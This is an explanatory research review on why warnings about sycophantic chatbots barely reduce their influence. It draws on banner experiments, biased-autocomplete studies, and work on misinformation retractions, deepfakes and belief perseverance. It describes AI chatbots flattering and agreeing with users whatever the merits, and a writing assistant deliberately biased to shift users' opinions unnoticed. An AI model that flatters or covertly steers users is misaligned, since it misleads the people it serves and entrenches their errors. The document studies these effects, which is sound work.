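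The best estimate is that the warning would only slightly reduce how much the woman who left her friend out of the trip feels she was in the right. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for this feeling on a 7-point scale. The warning would then lower her rating by around 0.14 points, compared with a difference of 1.03 points between an agreeing and a disapproving chatbot.

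### Why people may not apply a warning they have read

Someone can believe that chatbots flatter people and still not notice when one is flattering her. Hedrih reports that Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased, which they described as "blindness to sycophantic AI." To the user, the chatbot seems to have considered the facts and found that she is right, so she doesn't recognize its agreement as sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), citing Noshin and colleagues, likewise describes users as unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening.

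People can easily accept a general warning without applying it to themselves. A user who thinks she is right can believe the banner's warning that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, and still conclude that this time its agreement is deserved. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, citing research on the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also cite health research in which people act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible.

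Failure to notice sycophancy may not fully explain its influence. The sycophancy warning made people see the chatbot as less objective without significantly changing how right they felt. But their view of its objectivity changed so little that many may still have missed the sycophancy in their own conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues also offer an emotional explanation. They argue that warnings address what people think of the chatbot, whereas sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, validated and cared for. None of the banners reduced those feelings, which fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test whether people who felt more understood were more influenced. Other evidence counts against this explanation. When Cheng and colleagues made the replies warmer, people's judgments of the quarrel did not change significantly. In the political experiments, validation without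 facts made conversations more enjoyable but had little effect on how extreme people's views became.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could backfire by giving people a false sense that they understand how the chatbot works, which earlier studies had linked to greater reliance on AI advice. Their own results show no sign of a large effect of this kind. Both explicit warnings lowered trust, and the estimated effects on how much people felt they were in the right were all in the helpful direction.

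The best explanation may be the simplest one, that the woman can lower her opinion of the chatbot and still keep the reasons it gave her, especially if she has already started to put them in her own words. The autocomplete study is relevant here because its participants were writing down their own opinions.

### Biased autocomplete

Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote a short essay on a debated issue in an app that looked like an ordinary word processor. Some of them were offered sentence completions as they typed, from an AI model the researchers had set up to favor one side. Dolan (2026) describes how the experiments worked in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

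In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote on their own. People with the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 5-point scale than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggestions.

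The second experiment tested warnings. Weeks before the writing task, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants before the task that the AI assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Both groups' attitudes shifted toward the AI's side, and neither message reduced the shift. The attitudes of people who wrote without AI did not shift.

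Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people both before and after writing, and that "nothing helped." The later warning was a general disclaimer that the AI had been biased, not a correction telling people that a particular claim in their essay was false or unsupported.

This design avoids the main weakness of the banner experiment. The researchers had a group without AI and knew what people had thought weeks earlier, so they could establish that there was an influence to undo. But the 1,097 participants were divided among at least four groups (no AI, AI alone, AI with a warning and AI with a debriefing), leaving fewer than 300 in each. A comparison of two groups that size can miss an effect of nearly 0.2 standard deviations, although the earlier measurements would have made it somewhat more precise. Like the banner experiment, this one could have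 missed a modest benefit.

The researchers had expected the warnings to work because they thought the bias was swaying people without their noticing. Most participants who saw the biased suggestions described the AI as reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. If ignorance of the bias were the main problem, pointing it out should have helped.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest three other ways in which writing could have changed people's minds. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may read their own essay as evidence of what they think. Or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily after they have spent several minutes on them. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations, but in all three cases a warning about the AI would leave the essay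 and its arguments unchanged.

### Is co-writing like being agreed with?

Discussing a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot is similar in some ways to writing with a biased AI assistant. In both cases, the user contributes much of the material. She describes what happened and why she acted as she did, and the chatbot builds on her account, so the resulting justification is partly her own. People also tend to see the AI as balanced in both cases. If they have already adopted its arguments by the time they learn it is biased, the warning may not change what they believe.

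Williams-Ceci and colleagues set the AI's position regardless of what participants believed, so the assistant drew some people away from their earlier views. A sycophantic chatbot instead starts from the user's position and reinforces it. Someone who has drifted toward an assistant's position might notice that she used to think something else. The woman with the angry friend has no such clue, because she held the same view before the chat. This suggests that agreement would be harder to warn people about than biased autocomplete.

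Other differences could skew the comparison in either direction. People trying to finish a sentence may have less attention left to judge a suggestion than people reading a chatbot's reply. A view on fracking is also less personal than a view of one's own conduct.

Williams-Ceci wondered whether warnings would work better if people saw them at the same time as the biased suggestions. The banner experiment partly tested this, since its warnings stayed above the conversation throughout and still did little. But a fixed banner doesn't point to any particular reply, and people can stop looking at it. Neither team tested a warning attached to the specific sentence in which the AI took the user's side or slanted an argument.

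### Warnings against an AI that argues

People do heed some warnings about AI. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a chatbot argued against the views of everyone who held a clear position, and a short warning that AI can be instructed to persuade reduced attitude change by 48%. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also roughly halved a campaign chatbot's influence by showing people its persuasive purpose and instructions.

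Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced sycophancy's influence without significantly lowering trust in generative AI in general. In the banner experiment, trust fell but influence hardly changed, although that experiment measured trust in the particular chatbot. A fall in trust is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to work, so a company that tests its disclaimer by asking users whether they trust the chatbot could wrongly conclude either that the disclaimer works or that it doesn't.

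Part of the contrast may come from the size of the original influence. Without any disclosure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and halving that is easy to detect. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the agreeing chatbot made political attitudes only 2.68 percentage points more extreme. A warning that also halved this effect would reduce it by about 1.3 points, which a study of ordinary size could easily miss. Ibrahim and colleagues do cite one experiment by Marvel and Ju on sycophancy in political discussions, in which warning labels failed to reduce overconfidence.

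## Why do retracted claims keep influencing people?

Since the late 1980s, psychologists have found that people keep using a claim in their reasoning after learning that it was false, even when they remember the retraction. This continued influence effect only partly explains why AI disclaimers are weak. Retractions usually reduce people's reliance on a claim, sometimes by half or more, and they identify the claim that was false. A chatbot's disclaimer doesn't identify any particular claim, and the user often held the belief before the chat.

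### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments are in Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implied that someone had carelessly left volatile materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard version of the task, in which people read 10 to 15 such statements and then answer open-ended questions.

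Some questions test memory for the facts, while others call for an inference, such as "what could have caused the explosions?" To the second kind, people who remember that the closet was empty still answer that volatile materials made the fire intense, or that the insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence.

Researchers need two comparison groups to interpret these answers. One group reads the claim but no retraction, which shows how much the claim influences answers when nobody challenges it. The other never reads the claim, so its answers show how often people would mention it anyway. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a retraction typically brings reliance on the claim below the first group's level but often not down to the second group's.

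One possible reason is that readers draw many conclusions from a claim before they learn it is false, and can't find and revise them all. Johnson and Seifert tested this by correcting the claim immediately for some readers and later in the story for others. Both groups drew the same number of inferences from the false claim. Wording the retraction more clearly did not help either, and other researchers found that repeating it didn't help. A retraction worked much better when it included another explanation for the fire, such as arson materials found at the scene.

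The effect also depends on the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports a much weaker effect in a new story with the same structure as the warehouse fire story. *Did he or didn’t he?* (2025) pooled three experiments on retracted information about a person and found no conclusive evidence that the information still affected how likable he seemed or what people inferred about him. But the confidence interval for inferences ran from −0.02 to 0.52 standardized units, so a sizable effect remains possible.

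### A gap in the story or a failure of retrieval

One explanation is that people build a causal model of a story as they read it. For example, volatile materials might explain a series of explosions, and the explosions might explain the damage. Retracting the claim about the materials removes the cause of the explosions without supplying another. When asked about the explosions, readers can then either leave the cause out or use the discredited one. People tend to prefer a complete but incorrect model to an incomplete one, according to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025).

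The other explanation is that the retraction doesn't erase the claim from memory but is stored alongside it. A question about explosions quickly brings volatile materials to mind, because the two are closely associated. Recalling that the police later withdrew the claim is a separate step that takes more effort, and a reader who skips it uses the claim as if it were still true. The same reader can report the retraction when asked about it directly, because the question prompts her to recall it.

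Both explanations predict that an alternative cause will help, but for different reasons. If the problem is a gap in the reader's account of the fire, arson fills it, and the reader no longer needs the volatile materials to explain what happened. If the problem is retrieval, arson competes with the volatile materials as an answer, but the old claim is still in memory and readers should sometimes still use it. The retrieval explanation also predicts that readers will rely on the old claim less if something prompts them to check what they remember, even without an alternative.

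An alternative cause apparently has to be part of the story to make a retraction more effective. In a later study, Johnson and Seifert asked readers to come up with other causes themselves after the retraction, and this did not help.

### Warning people about the effect itself

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) tested whether a warning could provide that prompt. In the first experiment, 125 students read 14 messages about a minibus crash. The fourth message said the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. For everyone except a control group, the eleventh said the passengers were not elderly. After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out of the bus.

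Before the story, one group read a general warning that the media do not always check facts before releasing them. Another read a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect and gave two examples. A third group read no warning, but their retraction added that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers, out of 20 |
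|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning and retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning and retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction with an alternative | 2.22 |

The retraction alone reduced references by a fifth, which was not statistically significant. The general warning, the closest of these to "ChatGPT can make mistakes," added no significant benefit overall, although it helped students who remembered the retraction. The specific warning and the alternative worked about equally well, each cutting references by more than half. With only 25 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the general warning.

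The specific warning worked without filling the gap about who was on the bus, which supports the retrieval explanation. A second experiment combined the specific warning with the alternative. Average references fell to 1.04, but 17 of 42 students still made at least one. Nobody did in a group that had read about young hockey players from the beginning, so those references must have come from the retracted claim. Filling the gap was evidently not enough to stop people from using the claim.

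The second experiment also included 25 students who read the specific warning but no retraction. They averaged 4.64 references, compared with 5.06 for the students in the first experiment who read neither. The comparison across experiments is rough, but it suggests that the warning mostly helped people use a retraction. By itself, the warning gave them little reason to doubt that the passengers were elderly.

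### How much do corrections achieve?

In experiments, misinformation keeps some influence after a correction, though not always a large one. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05, or a standardized effect of about 0.1.

In a later meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín (2023) reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average pooled two different quantities. It counted how far a correction moved people away from the false claim as positive, and how much of the claim's influence remained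 afterward as negative.

Averaging the effect of corrections with the influence that remains after them can make corrections look ineffective. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 pounds not lost gives zero, even though the diet worked. When Simmons separated the two quantities, corrections had an effect of 0.48 and the remaining influence was 0.39.

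In *Reply to*, their response to the criticism, Chan and Albarracin (2025) put the effect of corrections at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. They defend the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections outweigh the remaining influence of the misinformation. On that reading, an average near zero means that corrections removed roughly half of the influence, not that they did nothing.

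"Roughly half" is only a loose summary. 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so the two averages come largely from different studies. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that researchers left ineffective corrections unpublished in one set of studies and small remaining effects unpublished in the other, which would inflate both averages. Simmons advises against citing any of the averages, including his own, because the experiments differ so much.

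The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. Even when a correction changes people's minds about a claim, it often has a limited effect on their attitudes and intentions, according to *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), a doctoral thesis on misinformation.

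### Confessions that people knew were fake

A deepfake is a video that AI has altered or generated to show someone doing or saying something they never did or said. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three preregistered experiments in which most participants watched a confession and then judged the speaker's guilt. In the first two, a hidden camera appears to catch a fictional local official named John Carter in a bar. In the transcript from their preprint, *Seeing is Believing*, he admits to taking a bribe and says the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

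Some people first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero labeled "impossible to say."

In the first experiment, with 175 people, the average guilt score was 0.87 among the 75 who had read the warning and −0.40 in the control group. Fifty-two of those 75 agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average score was also 0.87, and 28 of them cited what Carter said as a reason for thinking him guilty.

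The second experiment, with 275 people, also included people who saw the deepfake without a warning. The average guilt score was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed about 60% of the video's influence. That is a substantial benefit, though the groups had only 34 to 48 people each.

A vaguer warning, which only asked people to be aware that deepfakes exist, did almost as well, with average guilt at 0.73. Yet it had no detectable effect on whether people thought this video was fake. This is the reverse of what happened with the chatbot banners, which changed people's ratings of the chatbot more clearly than their judgments of the quarrel. The vague warning also made people less sure of Carter's guilt when the video was genuine, lowering the average from 2.18 to 1.49.

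In the third experiment, 223 people watched a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. The 30 who read the warning and agreed that the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.67, and half of them relied on the confession. The experiment had no control group, so Clark and Lewandowsky compared that average with zero, the rating people should give if they can't tell.

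These results do not prove that people were reasoning badly. The participants counted as believing the warning seem to have included some who said only that the video was maybe a deepfake, and someone that unsure can reasonably give a confession some weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that a fake video about a fictional person is an odd thing to judge. Some participants may have thought the question was about what happened in the story, although none of their written explanations suggested confusion.

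Larger experiments have since found a similar pattern. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that each recruited 1,250 people in the UK to read about a hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false made the politician seem less guilty, but still guiltier than he seemed to people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, even combining the warning with a voiceover that discredited the witness removed only about half of the deepfake's largest effect. The researchers suggest that rejecting the accusation left a gap in the story because nobody named another driver. They did not test whether naming one would have helped.

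Feelings about a person can also outlast belief in a claim about them. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage to their reputations faded within a week.

### When a warning fades faster than the message

In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget the cue that made them discount it, or stop connecting the cue with the message. Suppose an article normally shifts readers' opinions by 10 points, and half of that shift fades within a month. A note that the author is unreliable limits the initial shift to 2 points. If readers remember the arguments but not the note a month later, their shift may grow to 5 points, the same as for readers who never saw the note.

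A discredited message becomes more persuasive over time only under certain conditions. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, found this increase when both the message and the information discrediting it had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when the discrediting information came after the message, and when people were able or motivated to think about the message. Both need a strong impact because the message's influence can only recover if it was substantial and was suppressed at first.

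The sycophancy banner mostly does not meet these conditions. It appeared during the chat instead of afterward, and it reduced the chat's influence so little at first that hardly any could return later. The sleeper effect is a greater risk for a disclaimer that works well at first, especially one that people see after the conversation. A company that tests such a disclaimer only on the day of the chat could overestimate its benefit.

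The effect of a correction can also fade, even when it targets a specific claim. In an experiment from *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections accounted for 49% of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's reliance on false claims when researchers tested them immediately, but only 7% after a delay. The false claims' influence also fell, from 43% to 15%, so this was not a sleeper effect, but the corrections' influence fell proportionally more.

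### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The woman who left her friend out of the trip could remember the banner perfectly and still not have learned that anything the chatbot told her was false. If she keeps her belief, this is not the continued influence effect in the strict sense, because nobody has retracted anything. Neither explanation of the effect gives much reason to expect a disclaimer to help, since it removes no part of her story and isn't attached to any particular claim she might later recall. She is more like the students who read a warning about retractions but never received a retraction.

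A general warning can work about as well as a specific one, as the vague deepfake warning did. But the video was almost the only evidence against John Carter, so people who doubted it had little reason left to think him guilty. The woman, however, has her own memories of the trip, and doubting the chatbot doesn't make her doubt those.

The gap explanation also fits her case poorly because of her prior belief. People reading about the warehouse know only what the reports say about the fire, so a retraction can leave them without a cause. The woman already had her own explanation of the quarrel before she talked to the chatbot, and it is still complete if she discards everything the chatbot added. Only a competing account could replace it.

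A sycophancy warning offers an alternative explanation for why the chatbot agreed with her, but not for what happened between her and her friend. Research on retractions gives little reason to expect this to help much. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* found that telling people how an error had come about did not make a correction more effective.

Chatting with an AI may make a user's belief harder to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people have met the claim several times or attribute it to a credible source, and better when they fit the audience's worldview. An agreeing chatbot can repeat the user's position over many turns, and users often consider it objective. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* adds that people may entrench a false claim by working out causal explanations for it. Explaining one's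 side of a quarrel largely involves working out such explanations.

The most direct test of the comparison used an AI-written article instead of a conversation. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave 603 US adults either a neutral article or a one-sided one in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Some people who read the one-sided article then saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer. The disclaimer didn't significantly change how much they agreed with the article's position, and the data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

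Other participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. They trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the passage. This is more convincing evidence than the banner experiment that people can trust AI-generated information less and still be influenced by it, because comparison with a group that read a neutral article shows that the article did influence people.

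In a second experiment with 620 people, some participants read a short debunking with criticisms of the theory and a warning that much of the article's evidence was incorrect. This reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer passage about AI's flaws reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either. Only people who read both messages were statistically indistinguishable from those who had not read the misleading arguments. Information about the source may therefore be useful alongside a correction, even if it does little without one.

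Discrediting a source can reduce a claim's influence even without a correction. Spearing and colleagues note that in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024), Ecker, Prike and colleagues reduced people's reliance on false claims about fictional events by pointing out the source's conflict of interest or poor track record. This may have worked because those claims rested on the source's word, whereas the article gave arguments that readers could find convincing whoever wrote them. The chatbot in the quarrel is more like the article, because it mostly offers reasons.

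The participants in all these experiments were also judging strangers, invented events or an economic theory that few of them had firm views about. The woman is judging herself, and people can keep believing something about themselves even after learning that the evidence for it was made up.

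## Why does praise persist after people learn it was unearned?

People can keep believing praise after learning that it was unearned, probably because they have found their own reasons for thinking it true. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. It resembles the continued influence effect, where a retraction usually covers one detail of a story, but in belief perseverance people learn that all the evidence they were given was worthless. Praise can also improve people's mood or make them like whoever praised them. These effects can last too, but they don't show that people still believe the praise.

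### Invented scores

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the classic experiments. The participants, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers described this as a test of social sensitivity and empathy, then gave out scores unrelated to the answers. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a page on the website ChangingMinds, they told a third of the participants that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17, and a third 24.

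The researchers then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random before the task. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the students understood and accepted this. Yet the false scores still strongly influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future, so the scores affected their beliefs about themselves, not just their moods.

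Observers in the second experiment, who watched the task and overheard the debriefing, also kept their first impressions of the ability of the person doing the task. Observers have no stake in a stranger's score, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

Some students received a "process debriefing," in which the researchers also discussed perseverance, or how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it. Ross and colleagues found that this generally removed the students' false views of themselves, while the plain debriefing did not.

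A sycophancy warning is closer to the plain debriefing. It gives the woman who left her friend out of the trip a reason to doubt the chatbot, but doesn't prepare her for the possibility that she will keep her belief anyway. It is also less definite. The students learned for certain that their scores were invented, whereas she reads only that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong.

At the end of the warning experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues debriefed everyone, explaining plainly that they had assigned the chatbot its sycophantic stance and that its support was not an actual judgment. But they had already asked people about their quarrels, so the data don't show whether the debriefing changed anyone's mind.

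Later research also favors more detailed debriefings. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) note in *What happens after debriefing?* that researchers have had more success when they explained how they produced the false feedback or talked to each participant at greater length. In their own experiment with 439 people, they planted false details in participants' memories of an event. About a week later, the false details no longer had an effect on people whose debriefing had identified them. The experiment tested memories of an outside event rather than beliefs about oneself, but its results suggest that a debriefing should identify exactly what was false.

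Moods may be harder to reset. For her doctoral thesis, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, Miketta (2018) ran five studies in which some people received false negative feedback. They felt worse and saw more hostility in other people's behavior, and some aftereffects lasted a day or longer despite a debriefing. In two other studies, people felt worse after other players seemed to exclude them from a virtual ball game, and a debriefing that had worked well in earlier research did not help significantly. Pleasure from false praise might also last, but these studies tested only unpleasant experiences.

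### Reasons that outlive the evidence

Anderson and colleagues tested whether explaining a finding makes people hold on to it. They gave students short case studies of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter had made the risky choices in the version given to half of the students, and the cautious ones in the version given to the rest.

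In the second of their two experiments, some of the 60 students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers told most of the students that both cases were fictitious, and asked everyone for their own views about real firefighters, including how often successful and unsuccessful ones would choose the risky option on new test items. The table shows the difference between those two estimates, in percentage points.

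| What students did | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cases | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Read the cases, then learned they were fictitious | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Read the cases, explained them, then learned they were fictitious | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

The debriefing closed about 55% of the gap among students who had only read the cases, but 16% among those who had also written an explanation. With 10 students in each of the six groups, these percentages are imprecise. Writing an explanation made no significant difference on one of the three measures, though it did when the researchers combined all three.

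Every student in the experiment who wrote an explanation was also debriefed, so writing may have strengthened the belief beforehand instead of protecting it from the debriefing. Either way, students who had explained the pattern held the unsupported belief more strongly afterward than those who had not.

The students did not seem to doubt the debriefing. In interviews afterward, they could describe it accurately, and none suspected another trick. They still thought the pattern they had seen was the true one. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker predicted the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite, though students in the other group had been just as sure of it.

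Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation soon stops depending on the case that prompted it. A student who has reasoned that firefighters must take risks to save lives still finds this plausible after learning that the firefighter in the example doesn't exist. In their first experiment, students who wrote general reasons like this held on to their beliefs more than students who only restated what the two men had chosen. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

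Miketta's review of later research describes perseverance as robust, although psychologists still disagree about its cause. In a 1997 study by Davies, people who came up with their own explanations for an outcome held on to it after it was discredited more than people who read explanations written by others, even especially convincing ones. Fleming and Arrowood found less perseverance when people had to count backward before the debriefing, which presumably left them less time to think of reasons. But Carroll found that merely imagining an outcome had as much effect as explaining it, so perseverance may depend on how easily the outcome comes to mind.

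### From a written explanation to a chat

People get many chances to explain themselves when they discuss a quarrel with a chatbot. The chatbot tells the woman that leaving her friend out made sense, and she adds that he complained throughout their last trip. It agrees again, and she mentions how tired she was that month. By the end she has built a case for herself, much as the students did for the risk-taking firefighter. Those facts would still be true if she later learned that the chatbot would have taken her side whatever she had done.

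This is an inference from the older experiments. None of the chatbot studies described so far varied how much users explained themselves and then told them that the agreement was worthless. The autocomplete experiments come closest, since some people wrote out their opinions before learning that the assistant was biased. However, the assistant also supplied some of the words. For a cleaner test, researchers could give all participants the same sycophantic chatbot, have only half explain their actions to it, and then reveal its instructions to everyone.

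The number of reasons people give may also matter. According to Miketta, Nestler found that asking people for a few explanations made their beliefs persist, while asking for many could prevent this. People who struggle to think of a tenth reason may start to doubt the conclusion, but a chatbot that keeps suggesting reasons would remove that difficulty.

The students in the firefighter experiments had no real evidence, and the two groups held opposite beliefs that could not both be right. In the quarrel, however, the woman's reasons may be true. Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping a belief can be reasonable when discredited evidence has reminded someone of sound evidence. The remaining bias would come from what she hadn't thought about because the chatbot never asked, such as what her friend had been expecting.

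### Flattery that people see through

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, studied how praise affects people who know from the start that it is empty. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, and the rest received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, people who knew the praise was empty were in a better mood, enjoyed the interaction more and thought better of the computer. They also thought they had performed better, the only one of these results that concerns a belief about themselves.

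People responded to the empty praise much as others did to the sincere praise. But with about 14 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, so it doesn't show that knowing the praise was empty had no effect.

Later experiments with computers gave mixed results. In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Johnson and Gardner (2005) describe a study they had carried out with Wiles in which flattery worked only on experienced computer users. Flattery improved these users' mood and their ratings of the computer's performance, but they also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, so their reaction is poor evidence that flattery works on people who see through it. Most people in the researchers' informal survey assumed that experience protects people from flattery, and this study gives reason to doubt that.

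*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) reports that people found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made neutral comments, but were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to reject its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. People may therefore need spare attention to resist flattery, and someone upset about a quarrel may have little.

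The best-known study of obvious flattery is Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, published in 2010. According to their university, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 55 students in one experiment received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions of it. Three days later, they asked the students again about their attitudes and whether they would buy anything there.

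When people think about unearned flattery, they discount it and lower their opinion of the flatterer. But Chan and Sengupta told HKUST (2010) that "despite the correction, a positive impact of flattery may still be observed." The immediate favorable reaction remained alongside the more skeptical opinion and, according to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, had more influence than that opinion on what followed.

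Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study as a reason to expect little from warnings about sycophancy. The study supports that expectation for whether people like a chatbot and return to it. But the students were judging a store, and the reported results don't show whether they thought any better of themselves. The sycophancy warning also made people somewhat less likely to say they would return to the chatbot but did not clearly change their view of the quarrel, which is nearly the opposite pattern.

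Even without flattery, a liking can persist after the information that produced it is withdrawn. Miketta describes experiments by Sherman and Kim in which people saw Chinese characters paired with pleasant or unpleasant meanings. People still preferred the characters from the pleasant pairs after the researchers withdrew the meanings. Sherman and Kim argue that new facts can correct a belief but can't change the fact that someone had a feeling.

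### The feeling of being understood

Chatbot warnings may be weak because they don't take away the user's feeling of being understood, which other research suggests is a large part of what sycophantic chatbots offer. In a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation and recognition, but not significantly higher for practical advice.

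The researchers call this "effortless understanding." A friend has to listen and ask questions, and sometimes gets things wrong, before the user feels understood. In another of their studies, with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). It also made them feel more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

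For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked regularly with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of that difference, while greater certainty did not help explain it. The researchers didn't control who felt understood, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that feeling understood caused the difference.

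The evidence that feeling understood changes beliefs is much weaker. During the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. They also did not come to rate themselves significantly more favorably relative to the average person (d = 0.06), although Rathje and colleagues had found this effect after short political chats.

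Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,099 people, on interpersonal conflict. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral chatbot had. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot in their experiments on feeling "in the right," so this result makes it more likely that disapproval caused a good part of the difference they found. It doesn't settle the question, since people can feel surer of their own conduct without blaming anyone else.

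Feeling understood could still protect a belief indirectly. If the woman thinks she has talked about the trip enough, she may not raise it with anyone who would take her friend's side. The three-week study found no drop in the time people spent with others, but they could have spent it talking about other things.

### Believing that flattery works on other people

The third-person effect, in which people think a bias affects others but not them, may explain why warnings work poorly, but this has not been established. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask participants how easily they thought a chatbot could sway them or anyone else. Most users of the biased autocomplete denied that it had influenced them, which fits this explanation, but researchers would also need to show that those users expected it to influence other people.

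The perseverance experiments suggest that people can keep a belief without seeing themselves as exceptions, since observers in Ross and colleagues' experiment kept false impressions of someone else. In a later study by Guenther and Alicke, which Miketta also reviews, researchers gave people false feedback and then withdrew it. People who had received false praise held on to it no more than observers did, and people who had received false criticism gave it up more readily than observers did. People may therefore protect themselves from false criticism without being especially attached to false praise.

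But those researchers told participants that their own feedback was false, so the participants couldn't think the problem concerned someone else. The third-person effect could still weaken a chatbot warning, because users can easily assume that a general banner is meant for other people, but it has little to do with the older results.

### Believing that the praise was earned

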